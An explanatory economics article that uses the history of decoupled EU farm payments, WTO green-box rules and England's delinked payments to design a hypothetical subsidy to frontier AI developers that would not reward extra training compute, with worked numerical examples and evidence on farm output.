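# Decoupled grants to AI developers: what EU farm payments show about subsidies that do not depend on output

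## What would a decoupled grant to an AI developer be?

A decoupled payment is a subsidy whose amount does not depend on what the recipient now produces, on current prices or on the inputs the recipient now uses. A coupled payment depends on at least one of these. It might be a fixed sum per tonne of wheat, per cow or per hour of computing, so it grows as the recipient does more. Economists developed the distinction for agriculture, where governments wanted to support farm incomes without paying farmers to overproduce. *Decoupling* (Andersson, 2004) traces proposals for decoupled farm policy back to 1959 in the United States and 1961 in Europe. The European Union adopted the idea on a large scale from 2005, when it began to replace subsidies per hectare and per animal with a yearly sum based, in many member countries, on what each farm had received in 2000 to 2002. By 2015 decoupled payments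 made up two-thirds of the EU's farm budget, according to *Assessing potential coupling factors of European decoupled payments* (Boulanger, Philippidis and Urban, 2017).

Governments now subsidise artificial intelligence too, mostly in coupled form. A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, improves its models largely by scaling, which means spending more on compute, the computation used for training and research. A subsidy that makes compute cheaper therefore encourages scaling. A government might want to support such a company, for its strategic value or as compensation for new regulation, without giving it a reason to scale faster. Following the farm precedent, the government could offer a grant that depends on the company's past and not on its current training. Whether the company would then scale exactly as it would have without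 the money is an empirical question, and economists have studied the equivalent question for farms.

### A test of rules and a test of effects

Member governments of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1994 to limit farm subsidies that distort trade. *How coupled are decoupled farm payments?* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2007) describes the three "boxes" the agreement uses to classify subsidies. Amber-box subsidies distort trade most, and the agreement restricts them. Blue-box payments also distort trade but come with limits on production. Green-box subsidies distort trade minimally or not at all, and they are exempt from the limits.

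Annex 2 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture sets the conditions for the green box. A measure must have "no, or at most minimal, trade-distorting effects or effects on production". Taxpayers, and not consumers, must bear the cost, and the measure must not support prices. Paragraph 6 then adds five conditions for decoupled income support:

- (a) Clear criteria decide who is eligible, such as income, status as a producer or landowner, or the level of production or input use in a defined and fixed base period.
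- (b) The amount in any year does not depend on the type or volume of production after the base period.
- (c) The amount does not depend on prices after the base period.
- (d) The amount does not depend on the factors of production, such as land or labour, that the recipient employs after the base period.
- (e) The recipient need not produce anything.

Officials can check a draft scheme against this list before paying out any money, because every item concerns the scheme's terms. The annex counts payments in kind and forgone tax revenue as direct payments. It applies only to farm goods, but AI rules modelled on it would treat tax credits and free computing time the same way as cash payments.

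The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on economic policy, defines decoupling by a policy's effects. Its definition goes back to the economist Sean Cahill's *Calculating the Rate of Decoupling for Crops under CAP/Oilseeds Reform* (1997). A policy is fully decoupled if it does not influence the production decisions of the farmers who receive it and leaves the market to set prices. Supply and demand curves must therefore keep their position and shape, so that the market would react to a bad harvest as it would have without the policy. A weaker standard, effective full decoupling, requires only that output not exceed its level without the payment. Andersson notes that this standard is asymmetric, since a payment that reduces output meets it.

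Few real policies are fully coupled or fully decoupled, so economists also measure a degree of decoupling, which is the output response to a payment divided by the response to an equivalent price subsidy. A value of 0 means fully decoupled and 1 means fully coupled. (Andersson's version of the index reverses this, with 1 for full decoupling.) If a price cut would reduce output by 10% and a compensating payment restores three of those ten points, the degree of decoupling is 0.3. *OECD's work on agricultural policy* (Carmel Cahill, 2010) describes OECD simulations that make this kind of comparison, with price support as the benchmark. Price support distorted production five times as much as payments per hectare, which distorted it slightly more than payments based on historical entitlements. The ranking held in every check the OECD made, though Cahill was more cautious about the exact ratios.

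The two tests can give different results. The EU's farm reform of 1992 paid farmers per hectare of crop, which would fail condition (d) because land is a factor of production. Sean Cahill nonetheless estimated with a model that those payments were effectively fully decoupled for wheat, rapeseed and soybeans, partly because farmers also had to leave land idle and observe limits on planted area. A payment can also satisfy every rule and still change output. Andersson quotes a 1998 warning from the US Department of Agriculture that green-box programmes could have significant production effects if funding and participation were high enough. Bhaskar and Beghin concluded from about ten years of research that decoupled payments affect farmers' decisions through many channels, but that the measurable effects are small except on land values.

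Economists have not agreed on whether the EU's own payments are fully decoupled. Halmai and Elekes (2005), in *CAP Reform in the Light of the WTO Doha Round Negotiations*, judged that the scheme met the WTO's conditions and was also effectively fully decoupled in the OECD's sense. They wrote in the year the payments began, so they were judging the scheme's design and likely results. Twelve years later, Boulanger and colleagues wrote that it was still inconclusive whether the payments were fully decoupled.

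Rude (2007) notes in *Production Effects of the European Union's Single Farm Payment* that economists can check the effects definition against data, with some difficulty, but that it "provides no predictive advice for new policies". No government has yet paid a decoupled grant to an AI developer. The WTO's rules can guide the design of one, but any judgement of its effects has to rely on evidence from other payments and other recipients.

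### A fixed grant in numbers

The WTO's conditions approximate what economists call a lump-sum transfer, which Rude defines as a payment whose size the recipient cannot change by behaving differently. Such a transfer should not affect how much the recipient produces.

A producer earns 200√x from x units, each of which costs 10, so profit is 200√x − 10x. The units could be tonnes of wheat or blocks of training compute. Each additional unit earns less than the one before, and the producer expands until the next unit earns only what it costs. The next unit earns 100/√x, which equals 10 when x = 100. Revenue is then 2,000, cost is 1,000 and profit is 1,000.

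If the government pays a subsidy of 2 on every unit, a unit costs the producer 8. Since 100/√x equals 8 when √x = 12.5, x rises to 156.25. The government spends 2 × 156.25 = 312.5, but the producer's profit rises by only 250, to 1,250. The other 62.5 is wasted, because the extra 56.25 units cost 562.5 to produce and earn 500.

Suppose the government pays the same 312.5 as a fixed grant instead. Profit becomes 200√x − 10x + 312.5. The grant is the same whatever x is, so it doesn't affect whether the next unit is worth producing. That unit still earns 100/√x and costs 10, so the producer stays at 100 units, with a profit of 1,312.5. The output distortion, meaning the difference between output with and without a subsidy, is 56.25 under the coupled payment and zero under the grant. The grant also leaves the producer 62.5 better off than the coupled payment does, at the same cost to the taxpayer.

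| | No support | Subsidy of 2 per unit | Fixed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 100 | 156.25 | 100 |
| Cost to the government | 0 | 312.5 | 312.5 |
| Producer's profit | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,312.5 |
| Output distortion | 0 | 56.25 | 0 |

The right baseline for judging a grant's effect on output is no support at all. Andersson is explicit about this because reforms usually swap one kind of support for another. A producer who moves from the subsidy to the grant cuts output from 156.25 to 100, which is the unsubsidised level. Someone who compared only the years before and after would wrongly conclude that the grant had depressed production. For an AI developer, likewise, the baseline is what it would train with no public money, not what it trained while a tax credit was paying part of the bill.

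### What the neutral result assumes

The grant leaves x at 100 only because the example leaves several things out.

The claim that a decoupled grant leaves output unchanged assumes that the producer can finance every unit worth producing. If the same producer has only 800 in cash and cannot borrow, it buys 80 units, although 100 would be the most profitable number. A grant of 312.5 at the start of the year more than covers the other 20 units, so output rises by a quarter even though the grant's terms are still decoupled.

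The example assumes that revenue is certain and that the producer is indifferent to risk. In practice, farmers and AI companies both commit money before they know what the market will pay, and a producer who dislikes risk will produce less than the amount that maximizes expected profit. Rude distinguishes two ways support can affect output in this case. Payments that make income steadier reduce risk, which is an insurance effect. Any payment also makes its recipient richer, and a richer producer may be less cautious, which is a wealth effect. A fixed sum has no insurance effect, but it can have a wealth effect.

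The producer must also believe that the reference period will not change. Governments sometimes rebase a scheme, moving the reference period forward so that recent output counts towards future payments. If the producer expects each unit made today to add 1 to the value of later grants, a unit in effect costs 9, and x rises to about 123.

A further assumption is that the grant carries no duty to stay active. Suppose the producer also has overheads of 1,200 a year, which it can escape only by closing. Without support it loses 200 and closes. If it can close and keep the grant, it still closes, because it would have 312.5 after closing but only 112.5 if it stayed open. If it must stay open to receive the grant, it does so and produces 100 units that it otherwise would not. Recipients of the EU payment do not have to produce, but they must keep their land in good condition and follow environmental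 and animal-welfare rules. Rude suspects that these obligations, known as cross-compliance, may work like a production requirement when a farmer is deciding whether to quit.

Lastly, this farm research leaves out how rivals react. The producer in Rude's model takes market prices as given, which is reasonable for one cereal farm among very many. Boulanger and colleagues sort the research into five channels through which decoupled payments may affect output (land markets, risk, credit, expectations about future policy, and the allocation of labour). They do not include competitors' responses, which would matter more among a handful of companies racing to train the best model.

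Even if all five assumptions hold, a neutral grant is not necessarily a good policy. Rude points out that lump-sum payments do not correct externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders. If the hundredth unit already harms other people, the producer will still make it after receiving the grant.

### What current AI support depends on

A subsidy's terms determine whether it would meet the criteria in paragraph 6, and most of the public support that AI companies received or requested in 2025 and 2026 depends on current spending.

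Investment tax credits are the plainest case. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, Section 48D of the tax code, which returns a share of what companies spend on chip factories and on plants that make chipmaking equipment. The share was originally 25% and is 35% for property that enters service after 2025, according to *CHIPS Act Incentives 2026*, a guide for manufacturers (Quinn, 2026). OpenAI wrote to the White House on 27 October 2025 to ask for a wider credit, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It wanted the credit to cover AI data centres, producers of AI servers, and parts for the electrical grid, such as transformers and the special steel used in them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). OpenAI argued that the change would lower the cost of capital for AI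 infrastructure in the United States. The change would probably need legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*.

With a 35% credit, each extra dollar of data centre costs its owner 65 cents. In the worked example, the credit would cut the unit cost from 10 to 6.5 and raise x from 100 to about 237. The size of that increase depends on the example's revenue curve, and real developers may respond much less, but they would still have an incentive to build more.

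Quinn states that projects that have not begun construction by 31 December 2026 lose the existing credit altogether. Senators Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden have called for an extension, Thomson Reuters reports, and a bipartisan bill would widen the credit to upstream materials for chipmaking, which are far removed from data centres. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has taken its members' tax specialists to Congress to argue for the extension (Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*). In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a 12 November post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a data centre subsidy and urges Congress to let it expire on schedule.

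AI companies also use tax provisions that Congress wrote for business in general. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* found no federal tax benefit unique to data centres, though their owners could claim breaks for energy storage and efficiency. Research credits have been worth far more. *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta claimed that amount in research credits for AI data centres, and that seven Senate Democrats asked its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain how constructing such buildings counts as research. Meta says the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026) reports a parallel request to four companies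 for the value of their data centre deductions under the 2025 tax law. Whether or not Meta's data centres qualify, both the credit and the deductions grow with what a company spends in the tax year, so they are coupled.

A loan guarantee depends on how much the company borrows. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure in November 2025, then retreated to saying only that government should play its part. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares the idea with the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, under which the US government gave railway companies land along their track and lent them money for 30 years. The land was a coupled payment because it depended on the track. The essay criticizes the government for taking on the risk without securing fair access for the public, rather than for coupling the payment, and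 calls for any federal support for AI to carry a duty to provide such access.

Free or cheap computing time is a subsidy in kind. Britain's AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories give selected users time on public supercomputers, and India's IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, subsidises the hourly price of AI chips. These schemes mainly serve researchers and smaller firms. All of them would fail condition (d), because recipients gain only by using compute. In its section on general services, Annex 2 similarly exempts public spending on infrastructure such as electricity networks, but not subsidies to inputs or preferential user charges. By analogy, strengthening a grid that is open to everyone would qualify for the exemption, but cheap computing time for selected AI firms would not.

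Free hours that cannot be resold change behaviour if there are more of them than the recipient would have bought. The producer in the example would have bought 100 units. If it receives 30 free, it buys the other 70 and still pays 10 for the last one, so the voucher works exactly like cash. If it receives 150 free, it uses all 150. The same modest compute credit can therefore be nearly neutral for a frontier developer and strongly coupled for a start-up.

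Project grants reimburse the costs of work that the government has approved, so they fail condition (e) because the recipient has to do the work. Grants in return for equity are harder to classify. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with grants it had already awarded. The payment in a one-off purchase of shares does not grow with later output, and the same x maximizes profit whether an owner keeps 90% of it or all of it. But eligibility for such a deal does not depend on a base period, and a government that holds shares may have views about what the company should build.

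| Form of support | What the amount depends on | Condition in paragraph 6 that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Investment tax credit | Current spending on eligible plant | (d) |
| Research credit or equipment deduction | Spending in the tax year | (d) |
| Loan guarantee | Current borrowing for construction | (d) |
| Free or discounted computing time | Hours used | (d) |
| Project grant | Costs of an approved project | (d) and (e) |
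| Purchase of equity | Price and number of shares | (a); others if conditions attach |

### Specifying the grant

A decoupled grant to a frontier developer is a hypothetical design, with no known published proposal behind it. Its terms can follow paragraph 6 closely:

1. General taxation pays for it, with no levy on the users of AI and no guaranteed price for AI services.
2. A company is eligible if, in a closed reference period, say 2023 to 2025, it trained at least one model above a published compute threshold.
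3. The company's share of all eligible training compute in those years fixes its share of a yearly pool. With a pool of $1 billion, a company that accounted for 30% of the compute would receive $300 million every year for ten years.
4. The sum does not vary with the company's present training compute, chips, staff, models or prices.
5. The company receives the money whether it doubles its training, halves it or gives up AI altogether.
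6. The law fixes the reference period and the final payment in advance and makes no provision to update either.

The second and third terms do use past compute, which condition (a) allows because it accepts factor use in a defined and fixed base period as a criterion. Developers must no longer be able to add to that record when the scheme is announced. If a government announced the scheme in 2026 and counted compute used in 2027, the payment would be coupled for 2027. The EU avoided this because its reference years ended in 2002, before ministers agreed the reform in June 2003.

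The design leaves out two features of the farm scheme. EU farmers held entitlements, each a right to one payment, and had to match each one with a hectare of eligible land every year to claim the money. A developer would not have to show that it still owns any data centres or chips. The grant also has no counterpart to cross-compliance, because conditions such as the open access the Brookings essay recommends, or a safety programme for new models, would require the company to stay active by offering a service or training models. A government that wants such rules could impose them on all developers through separate legislation, whether or not they receive the grant.

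Suppose that Meta's $6.6 billion research credit had fallen within the reference period and that Congress then abolished research credits for data centres. Under a farm-style conversion, Meta would still receive $6.6 billion a year, as EU farmers went on receiving sums that matched their old subsidies, but it would pay the full price of its next data centre. Its construction would probably be slower than in the years of the credit because the coupled incentive would be gone. The output distortion of the new grant would instead be Meta's training compute with the $6.6 billion minus its training compute with neither the grant nor the credit.

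## How did the EU separate farm payments from output?

### From price support to payments per hectare

Until 1992 the EU's common agricultural policy (CAP) supported farmers mainly through prices. Public agencies bought farm goods at a guaranteed "intervention" price when the market was weak, and border protection kept out cheaper imports. The agencies often bought processed products such as butter, beef carcasses and white sugar, as Tranter, Swinbank and colleagues note in *Implications for food production, land use and rural development*. Farmers received more support for each extra tonne they produced, so support was fully coupled to output.

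High prices led farmers to produce almost permanent surpluses of the main commodities. The EU dealt with these surpluses by paying for private storage, subsidising exports and destroying produce, according to *Single Payment Scheme (SPS)* (2011), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog. This was expensive, and other countries criticised price support in trade negotiations.

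The 1992 reform, named after Ray MacSharry, then the EU's agriculture commissioner, cut the intervention prices for cereals and beef. It compensated farmers with yearly payments for each hectare they sowed and each animal they kept. Larger farms also had to leave part of their land idle, and regional or national ceilings limited the total. The payments did not depend on the weight of output, but farmers still had to farm to receive them. A farmer who raised the wheat yield from six tonnes per hectare to seven received no extra payment, but one who sowed another hectare did.

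The WTO agreement of 1994 gave the EU a reason to go further, because decoupled payments were exempt from its limits. The next reform, Agenda 2000, which EU leaders agreed in Berlin in 1999, continued the move from price support to direct payments but kept those payments coupled. It also divided the CAP into two "pillars", the first for market measures and direct payments and the second for rural development.

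### The decision of 2003

In July 2002 the agriculture commissioner, Franz Fischler, used the planned mid-term review of Agenda 2000 to propose decoupling. At the time, payments per hectare and per animal made up 61% of CAP spending on price and income support, according to Tranter and colleagues. Ministers agreed the reform in Luxembourg in June 2003, and the new Single Payment Scheme (SPS) started in most member countries in 2005.

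The EU separated farm payments from output mainly because of budget and trade pressures, according to *EU-wide impacts of the 2013 CAP direct payments reform*, a study of a later reform. Ten countries were due to join the EU in 2004, which strained the farm budget, and other WTO members were pressing the EU to reduce trade distortions. The EU also wanted farmers to respond to market demand rather than subsidy rules. In Portugal, for example, farmers grew sunflowers largely to collect the subsidy, and the crop lost money without it. The practice was called *girassídio*, which Tranter and colleagues translate as "sunflowersidy".

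Governments worried that farmers might abandon poor land once payments no longer required them to use it, and that cereal farmers might use their payments to move into fruit and vegetables, where established growers received none. The EU therefore attached conditions to the payment, which made the Single Payment Scheme (SPS) less decoupled than it could have been. In 1991 the economist Stefan Tangermann had proposed a bond scheme, which Tranter and colleagues describe as more decoupled because it would have ended every future link with farmland and farming activity. The hypothetical grant to AI developers is closer to Tangermann's bond than to the SPS.

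### How a farm claimed its payment

The original version of the scheme worked as follows:

1. The government worked out the average direct payments that the farm received each year in the reference period, 2000 to 2002.
2. It then worked out the average number of hectares behind those claims. The farm received one entitlement for each of these hectares.
3. Dividing the average payment by the average area gave the value of each entitlement. Tranter and colleagues use the example of a farm that received an average of €17,334 on 107 hectares, which gives 107 entitlements worth €162 each.
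4. Every year the farmer "activated" the entitlements by declaring an equal number of eligible hectares. The payment did not depend on what grew there, or on whether the farmer grew anything.
5. Farmers could trade entitlements within their country, or within a region if the government set that limit.

The cross-compliance rules came from 18 EU laws on the environment, animal welfare, and public, animal and plant health. Each country defined the "good agricultural and environmental condition" in which farmers had to keep their land. The rules applied to the whole farm, not only the hectares on which farmers claimed payment. Farmers who broke them could lose part of the payment.

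Finally, the EU took a percentage of each farm's direct payments above €5,000 and moved the money to rural development, which it called modulation. The rate was 3% in 2005, 4% in 2006 and 5% from 2007. At 5%, the farm in the example lost about €617 of its €17,334.

A farm with E entitlements worth v each, and with H eligible hectares in the current year, therefore had a payment before deductions of

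v × min(E, H).

A farm's history set its maximum payment, but its current land determined how much of that it could claim. If the example farm shrank from 107 hectares to 100, it lost 7 × €162 = €1,134 a year. If it grew to 120 hectares, it gained nothing unless it bought more entitlements. The payment was therefore a fixed sum for a farm deciding whether to expand, but a subsidy per hectare for one deciding whether to give up land. A grant that required an AI developer to keep a minimum amount of computing capacity would have the same asymmetry.

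### Three ways to value an entitlement

Governments could choose from three models for setting the value of entitlements. Under the historical model, each farm's payment was based on the subsidies it had received in the reference period. Under the regional model, the government pooled the money for a region and paid the same rate on every eligible hectare. The hybrid model combined the two.

Suppose a region contains only two farms of 100 hectares each. Farm A raised beef cattle intensively and received €40,000 a year from 2000 to 2002. Farm B grazed a few sheep and received €10,000 a year. In this example, the hybrid model weights the historical and regional values equally.

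| | Historical | Regional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each of A's entitlements | €400 | €250 | €325 |
| Value of each of B's entitlements | €100 | €250 | €175 |
| A's yearly payment | €40,000 | €25,000 | €32,500 |
| B's yearly payment | €10,000 | €25,000 | €17,500 |
| Total | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

If Farm A now sells all its cattle but keeps its land in good condition, its payment stays the same under all three models. Under the 1992 rules, it would have lost its payments for those animals. The models divide the money differently between the two farms, but none pays either farm more for producing more.

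Payments depend on land under all three models. If A gives up 20 hectares under the historical model, it can activate only 80 entitlements and its payment falls to €32,000. If B takes on those 20 hectares, it receives nothing extra, because it has no entitlements to match them. B can buy A's 20 unused entitlements, worth €400 a year each, and collect another €8,000 a year.

Most countries that adopted the SPS chose the historical model, including Portugal, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland used a "static" hybrid, in which the mix of historical and flat-rate payments stayed the same. Germany and England began with "dynamic" hybrids, which moved towards a flat rate over several years. Agence Europe's *Single payment scheme criticised by Court of Auditors* reports about twenty variants across the EU.

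The auditors found faults in both main models. Under the historical model, payments no longer matched what farms were doing, and some farmers bought entitlements speculatively where governments had not restricted such purchases. The regional model shared the money more evenly but passed more of it into land prices and rents. The auditors recommended that the EU base entitlements on current farming conditions. That would have made the payments fairer, but the gap they criticised between payments and current activity is also what makes payments decoupled.

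### A flat payment in the newer member states

Most of the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 did not use entitlements. The European Court of Auditors' *The effectiveness of the Single Area Payment Scheme as a transitional system* (2012) explains that most of their administrations had never managed direct payments, and that their farms ranged from very large businesses to many small family holdings. The EU therefore offered them a simpler option, the Single Area Payment Scheme (SAPS). Ten countries adopted it, including Poland, Hungary and Romania, while Malta and Slovenia moved to the SPS in 2007.

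Each government divided its yearly budget for the scheme by the country's agricultural area and paid the resulting rate on every eligible hectare. For example, a budget of €200 million and an area of two million hectares would give €100 per hectare. If claims exceeded the budget, the government reduced the rate for everyone. Farmers did not have to produce anything, but they had to keep the land in good condition.

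SAPS had no personal reference period, so a farmer who acquired another eligible hectare received another payment. The EU limited this for the countries that joined in 2004 by counting only land that was in good agricultural condition on 30 June 2003. A Polish farmer who later brought abandoned land back into use received no payment for it. Bulgaria and Romania had no such date, so farmers there could claim on abandoned land that they took back into cultivation after their country joined. The scheme gave them a reason to farm more land, even though it did not require any output.

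### Which links to farming remained

Farmers had to activate their SPS entitlements on land each year, and the scheme restricted how they could use that land. Land under forest or permanent crops, such as vines and fruit trees, was not eligible, and at first the scheme also excluded land used for fruit, vegetables and most potatoes. A cereal farmer who switched to one of these uses could therefore lose part of the payment. This meant the payment still influenced what farms produced, even though it did not depend on how much.

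The duty of upkeep was meant to stop farmers abandoning their land, but in practice it was often weak. The auditors found that some countries had reduced the minimum farming activity to none, and that people with little or no agricultural business could collect the payment. Under SAPS, some governments legally paid public bodies that managed state land and did no other farming. The auditors saw this as poor targeting of farm support. However, a weak duty of upkeep brings the scheme closer to the WTO's condition that recipients need not produce anything.

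Some governments also kept part of the old subsidies coupled to production. They could leave 25% of the former arable payment coupled, as France in particular did. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden kept some livestock payments coupled. Governments could also reserve up to 10% of their national ceilings for specific kinds of support, including aid linked to production, and a 2009 regulation widened the list of permitted purposes. EU auditors later found too little evidence that these measures were necessary or relevant, according to wired-gov's *Weaknesses in the implementation framework of specific agricultural support* (2013). A French farm and a Welsh farm could therefore face different incentives under the same EU scheme, which matters for any study that treats 2005 as a single event across Europe.

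### From 2015 to the talks on the next budget

The EU replaced the SPS with the Basic Payment Scheme (BPS) on 1 January 2015. Farmers still activated entitlements on eligible land, but governments had to reduce the differences in entitlement value between farms. They could either keep the old entitlements or issue new ones based on each farm's eligible area in 2015, if the farm had qualified for direct payments in 2013. Issuing new ones moved the base to a more recent year, so farmers' recent decisions about land affected their payments.

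The reform also brought back conditions on how farmers worked. Governments had to spend 30% of their direct payment budgets on a "green payment" for farmers who diversified their crops, maintained permanent grassland and set aside areas of ecological interest. The basic payment accounted for only about half of the available support, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the impact of the CAP measures* (2021). Most governments could spend up to 13% of their budgets on coupled payments. In 2015 these made up about 10% of direct payments across the EU, ranging from zero in Germany to 57% in Malta. The beef and veal sectors received the most.

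Under the rules for 2023 to 2027, each country writes its own strategic plan for the CAP. The main decoupled payment is now called basic income support for sustainability, and governments can pay it through entitlements or as a flat amount per hectare. Stricter conditions have replaced cross-compliance and the green payment. Governments must reserve about a quarter of their direct payments for voluntary environmental schemes, and they can still fund some coupled support.

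The rules after 2027 are undecided. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the two pillars and merging their money into a single fund that would also pay for regional development, fisheries and other policies. The proposal guarantees a minimum amount for farm income support, but in practice this is a cut from the CAP's present budget, according to Plataforma Tierra's *Las negociaciones de la PAC post 2027* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ministers propose shake-up of farm subsidies* (2026) reports that agriculture ministers announced a partial negotiating position on the new CAP rules on 26 October 2026. They favour support for "active farmers" but leave the funding to the wider talks on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. National leaders must agree that budget unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent to it. The ministers must also negotiate the farm rules with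 the Parliament.

### England's delinked payments

England went further than the EU after the United Kingdom left. The government began reducing BPS payments in 2021, took the last claims in 2023 and ended the cross-compliance rules on 1 January 2024, according to *Farming 2050 Annex 2* from Defra, the department responsible for farming. Since 2024 the government has made "delinked payments", which require neither land nor entitlements.

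*Delinked payments*, the Rural Payments Agency's official guidance, defines a business's reference amount as the average of its BPS payments for 2020, 2021 and 2022, counting any year without a payment as zero. Later changes in the size of the farm or the use of the land do not affect this amount. Recipients can stop farming and still be paid, and if a company closes, its former owners can have the money sent to another bank account.

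Delinked payments are the closest match among the farm schemes to the grant proposed for AI developers. They have a closed base period, do not depend on current inputs and do not require recipients to stay in business. However, to qualify, a business generally had to make a valid BPS claim in 2023, after the base period. A farmer who gave up all eligible land after the 2022 claim could not claim in 2023 and received no delinked payments, so farmers had a reason to keep some land until the deadline on 15 May 2023, but not after it.

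The government also reduced the payments quickly. It cut the first £30,000 of each reference amount by 76% in 2025, and by 98% in 2026 and 2027, as AHDB's *Another steep drop in delinked payments in 2026* (2025) reports. A farm with a reference amount of £30,000 thus received £7,200 in 2025 and £600 in 2026. Because the government now pays nothing on amounts above £30,000, no farm can receive more than £600. Total spending on direct payments in England fell from £813 million in the financial year 2024–25 to £265 million in 2025–26, according to FarmingUK's *SFI spending surges to £738m as direct payments plunge* (2026). The government planned to spend only £20 million on delinked payments in 2026–27, and the last payments are due in 2027.

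A parliamentary committee debated the final cuts on 1 June 2026 (Hansard, *Draft Agriculture (Delinked Payments) (Reductions) (England) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Angela Eagle, the farming minister, said that the largest 10% of firms had received half of the money under the previous scheme and that delinked payments did nothing for soil, wildlife or innovation. Without the cuts, they would have cost £1.8 billion a year and left too little for environmental schemes, which pay farmers for specific work. The Conservative MP Robbie Moore accepted the end of the payments but objected to the speed. He said that farmers had expected a gradual decline until 2028 and that the main environmental scheme had been closed to new applicants since March 2025. That scheme reopened in stages later in 2026, but in November *Farmers left with £600 delinked payments after SFI shut-out* (Case, 2026) still described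 a growing gap in support for thousands of farmers.

English farmers knew their reference amounts and the final year of payments in advance, but the government set the reductions year by year. Farmers therefore could not rely on the amounts, even though farming differently would not change them. A ten-year grant to an AI developer would carry the same risk unless the law fixed the sum for every year, and even then a later parliament could repeal the law.

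## Did farm output change when the payments were decoupled?

Economists can compare a farm's output under the decoupled payment with its output under the coupled payments that payment replaced, or with its output with no payment at all. The first comparison measures the effect of the reform, and the second measures how much the decoupled payment still distorts output. A government planning a new grant for AI developers would need the second comparison.

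Suppose a region harvested 100,000 tonnes of grain a year under coupled payments and 97,000 tonnes after the reform. If it would have harvested 96,000 tonnes with no payment, the decoupled payment adds 1,000 tonnes where the coupled payments added 4,000, and the degree of decoupling is 0.25. If it would have harvested only 80,000 tonnes, the decoupled payment adds 17,000 tonnes where the coupled payments added 20,000, and the degree is 0.85. The harvest falls by 3% in both cases, so the fall alone cannot show how much distortion remains. To measure that, economists need to know the harvest with no payment, which they can rarely observe because most EU farms went straight from one kind of payment to the other.

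### Ireland from 2005 to 2008

Ireland decoupled all its direct payments at once in 2005. Howley, Hanrahan and Donnellan, in *The 2003 CAP reform*, used a model of EU farming to estimate what Irish farmers would have done under full coupling and under none. The model's equations describe how farmers adjust their crop areas and herds to prices and subsidies, and the data behind them run from 1973 to 2005. A multiplier sets how far farmers respond to the decoupled payment. For cattle, for example,

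incentive price = market price + m × payment.

With m = 0, farmers respond only to the market price. With m = 1, they respond to the decoupled payment as they did to the old coupled payments. Howley and colleagues ran the model with each value and compared the projections with Ireland's official statistics. Farmers keep suckler cows, in the second row of the table, to raise calves for beef.

| Change from 2005 to 2008 | Projected with no coupling | Actual | Projected with full coupling | Implied degree of decoupling |
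|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain area | −11% | +14% | +24% | 25/35 = 0.71 |
| Suckler cows | −8% | −3% | −1.5% | 5/6.5 = 0.77 |

The last column shows how far the actual figure is from the projection with no coupling, as a share of the distance between the two projections. For example, the actual grain area is 25 percentage points above the projection with no coupling, and the two projections are 35 points apart. Howley and colleagues concluded that, in the short term, Irish farmers came closer to treating the payment as coupled than as decoupled.

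The grain figure is probably too high. Howley and colleagues used projected prices, but cereal prices were very high in 2007 and 2008. At those prices, Renwick, Jansson and colleagues, in *The Economic Impact of allowing Partial Decoupling*, would expect farmers to grow about as much grain without coupled payments as with them. If high prices led Irish farmers to sow more grain than the model allowed for, the calculation wrongly credits the extra area to the payment. If that extra area is s percentage points, both projections should be s points higher, and the implied degree falls to (25 − s)/35, which is 0.43 if s is 10 and zero if s is 25. Rerunning the model with actual prices would show how large s was.

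For suckler cows, the price error works in the opposite direction, because expensive grain raises the cost of cattle feed and should have reduced the herd further. However, in 2008 Ireland began paying farmers for each suckler cow, on conditions such as attending training courses, which gave them a new reason to keep cows. Breeding herds also take years to adjust. The two projections for cows are only 6.5 points apart, so a one-point error changes the implied degree by 0.15.

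Howley and colleagues acknowledge that three years may also be too short for farmers to realise that they could stop producing and still be paid. Renwick and colleagues report that output in the United Kingdom barely changed in the first year after decoupling, even though some production clearly lost money. They suggest that farmers may have been reacting to uncertainty about the new system and had not yet made long-term decisions.

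The choice of multiplier matters more over a longer period. In the projections to 2020, Irish grain production rises by 10% with no coupling, which leaves Ireland a net importer of grain, and by 56% with full coupling, which makes it a net exporter. The suckler herd shrinks by 31% with no coupling and by 20% with full coupling. Howley and colleagues attribute the smaller difference for cattle to the many part-time and hobby farmers in that sector, who respond less to changes in support.

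### Estimates from Italian farm accounts

Research on Italian arable farms produced much lower figures. In *Modelling the impact of the CAP Single Farm Payment on farm investment*, Sckokai and Moro (2009) used farm accounts from 1994 to 2002 to estimate a model of how farmers who dislike risk choose their output and investment over time. They then simulated a 10% rise in the intervention price of cereals and equivalent rises in the area payments of the 1990s and in the SPS.

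According to Boulanger and colleagues, the higher intervention price raised total cereal output by 2.6%, the area payments raised it by about 0.5% and the SPS raised it by 0.07%. Measured against price support, the degree of decoupling for all cereals was 0.17 for the area payments and 0.03 for the SPS. For individual crops, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 for the area payments and from 0.01 to 0.15 for the SPS, with maize lowest in both.

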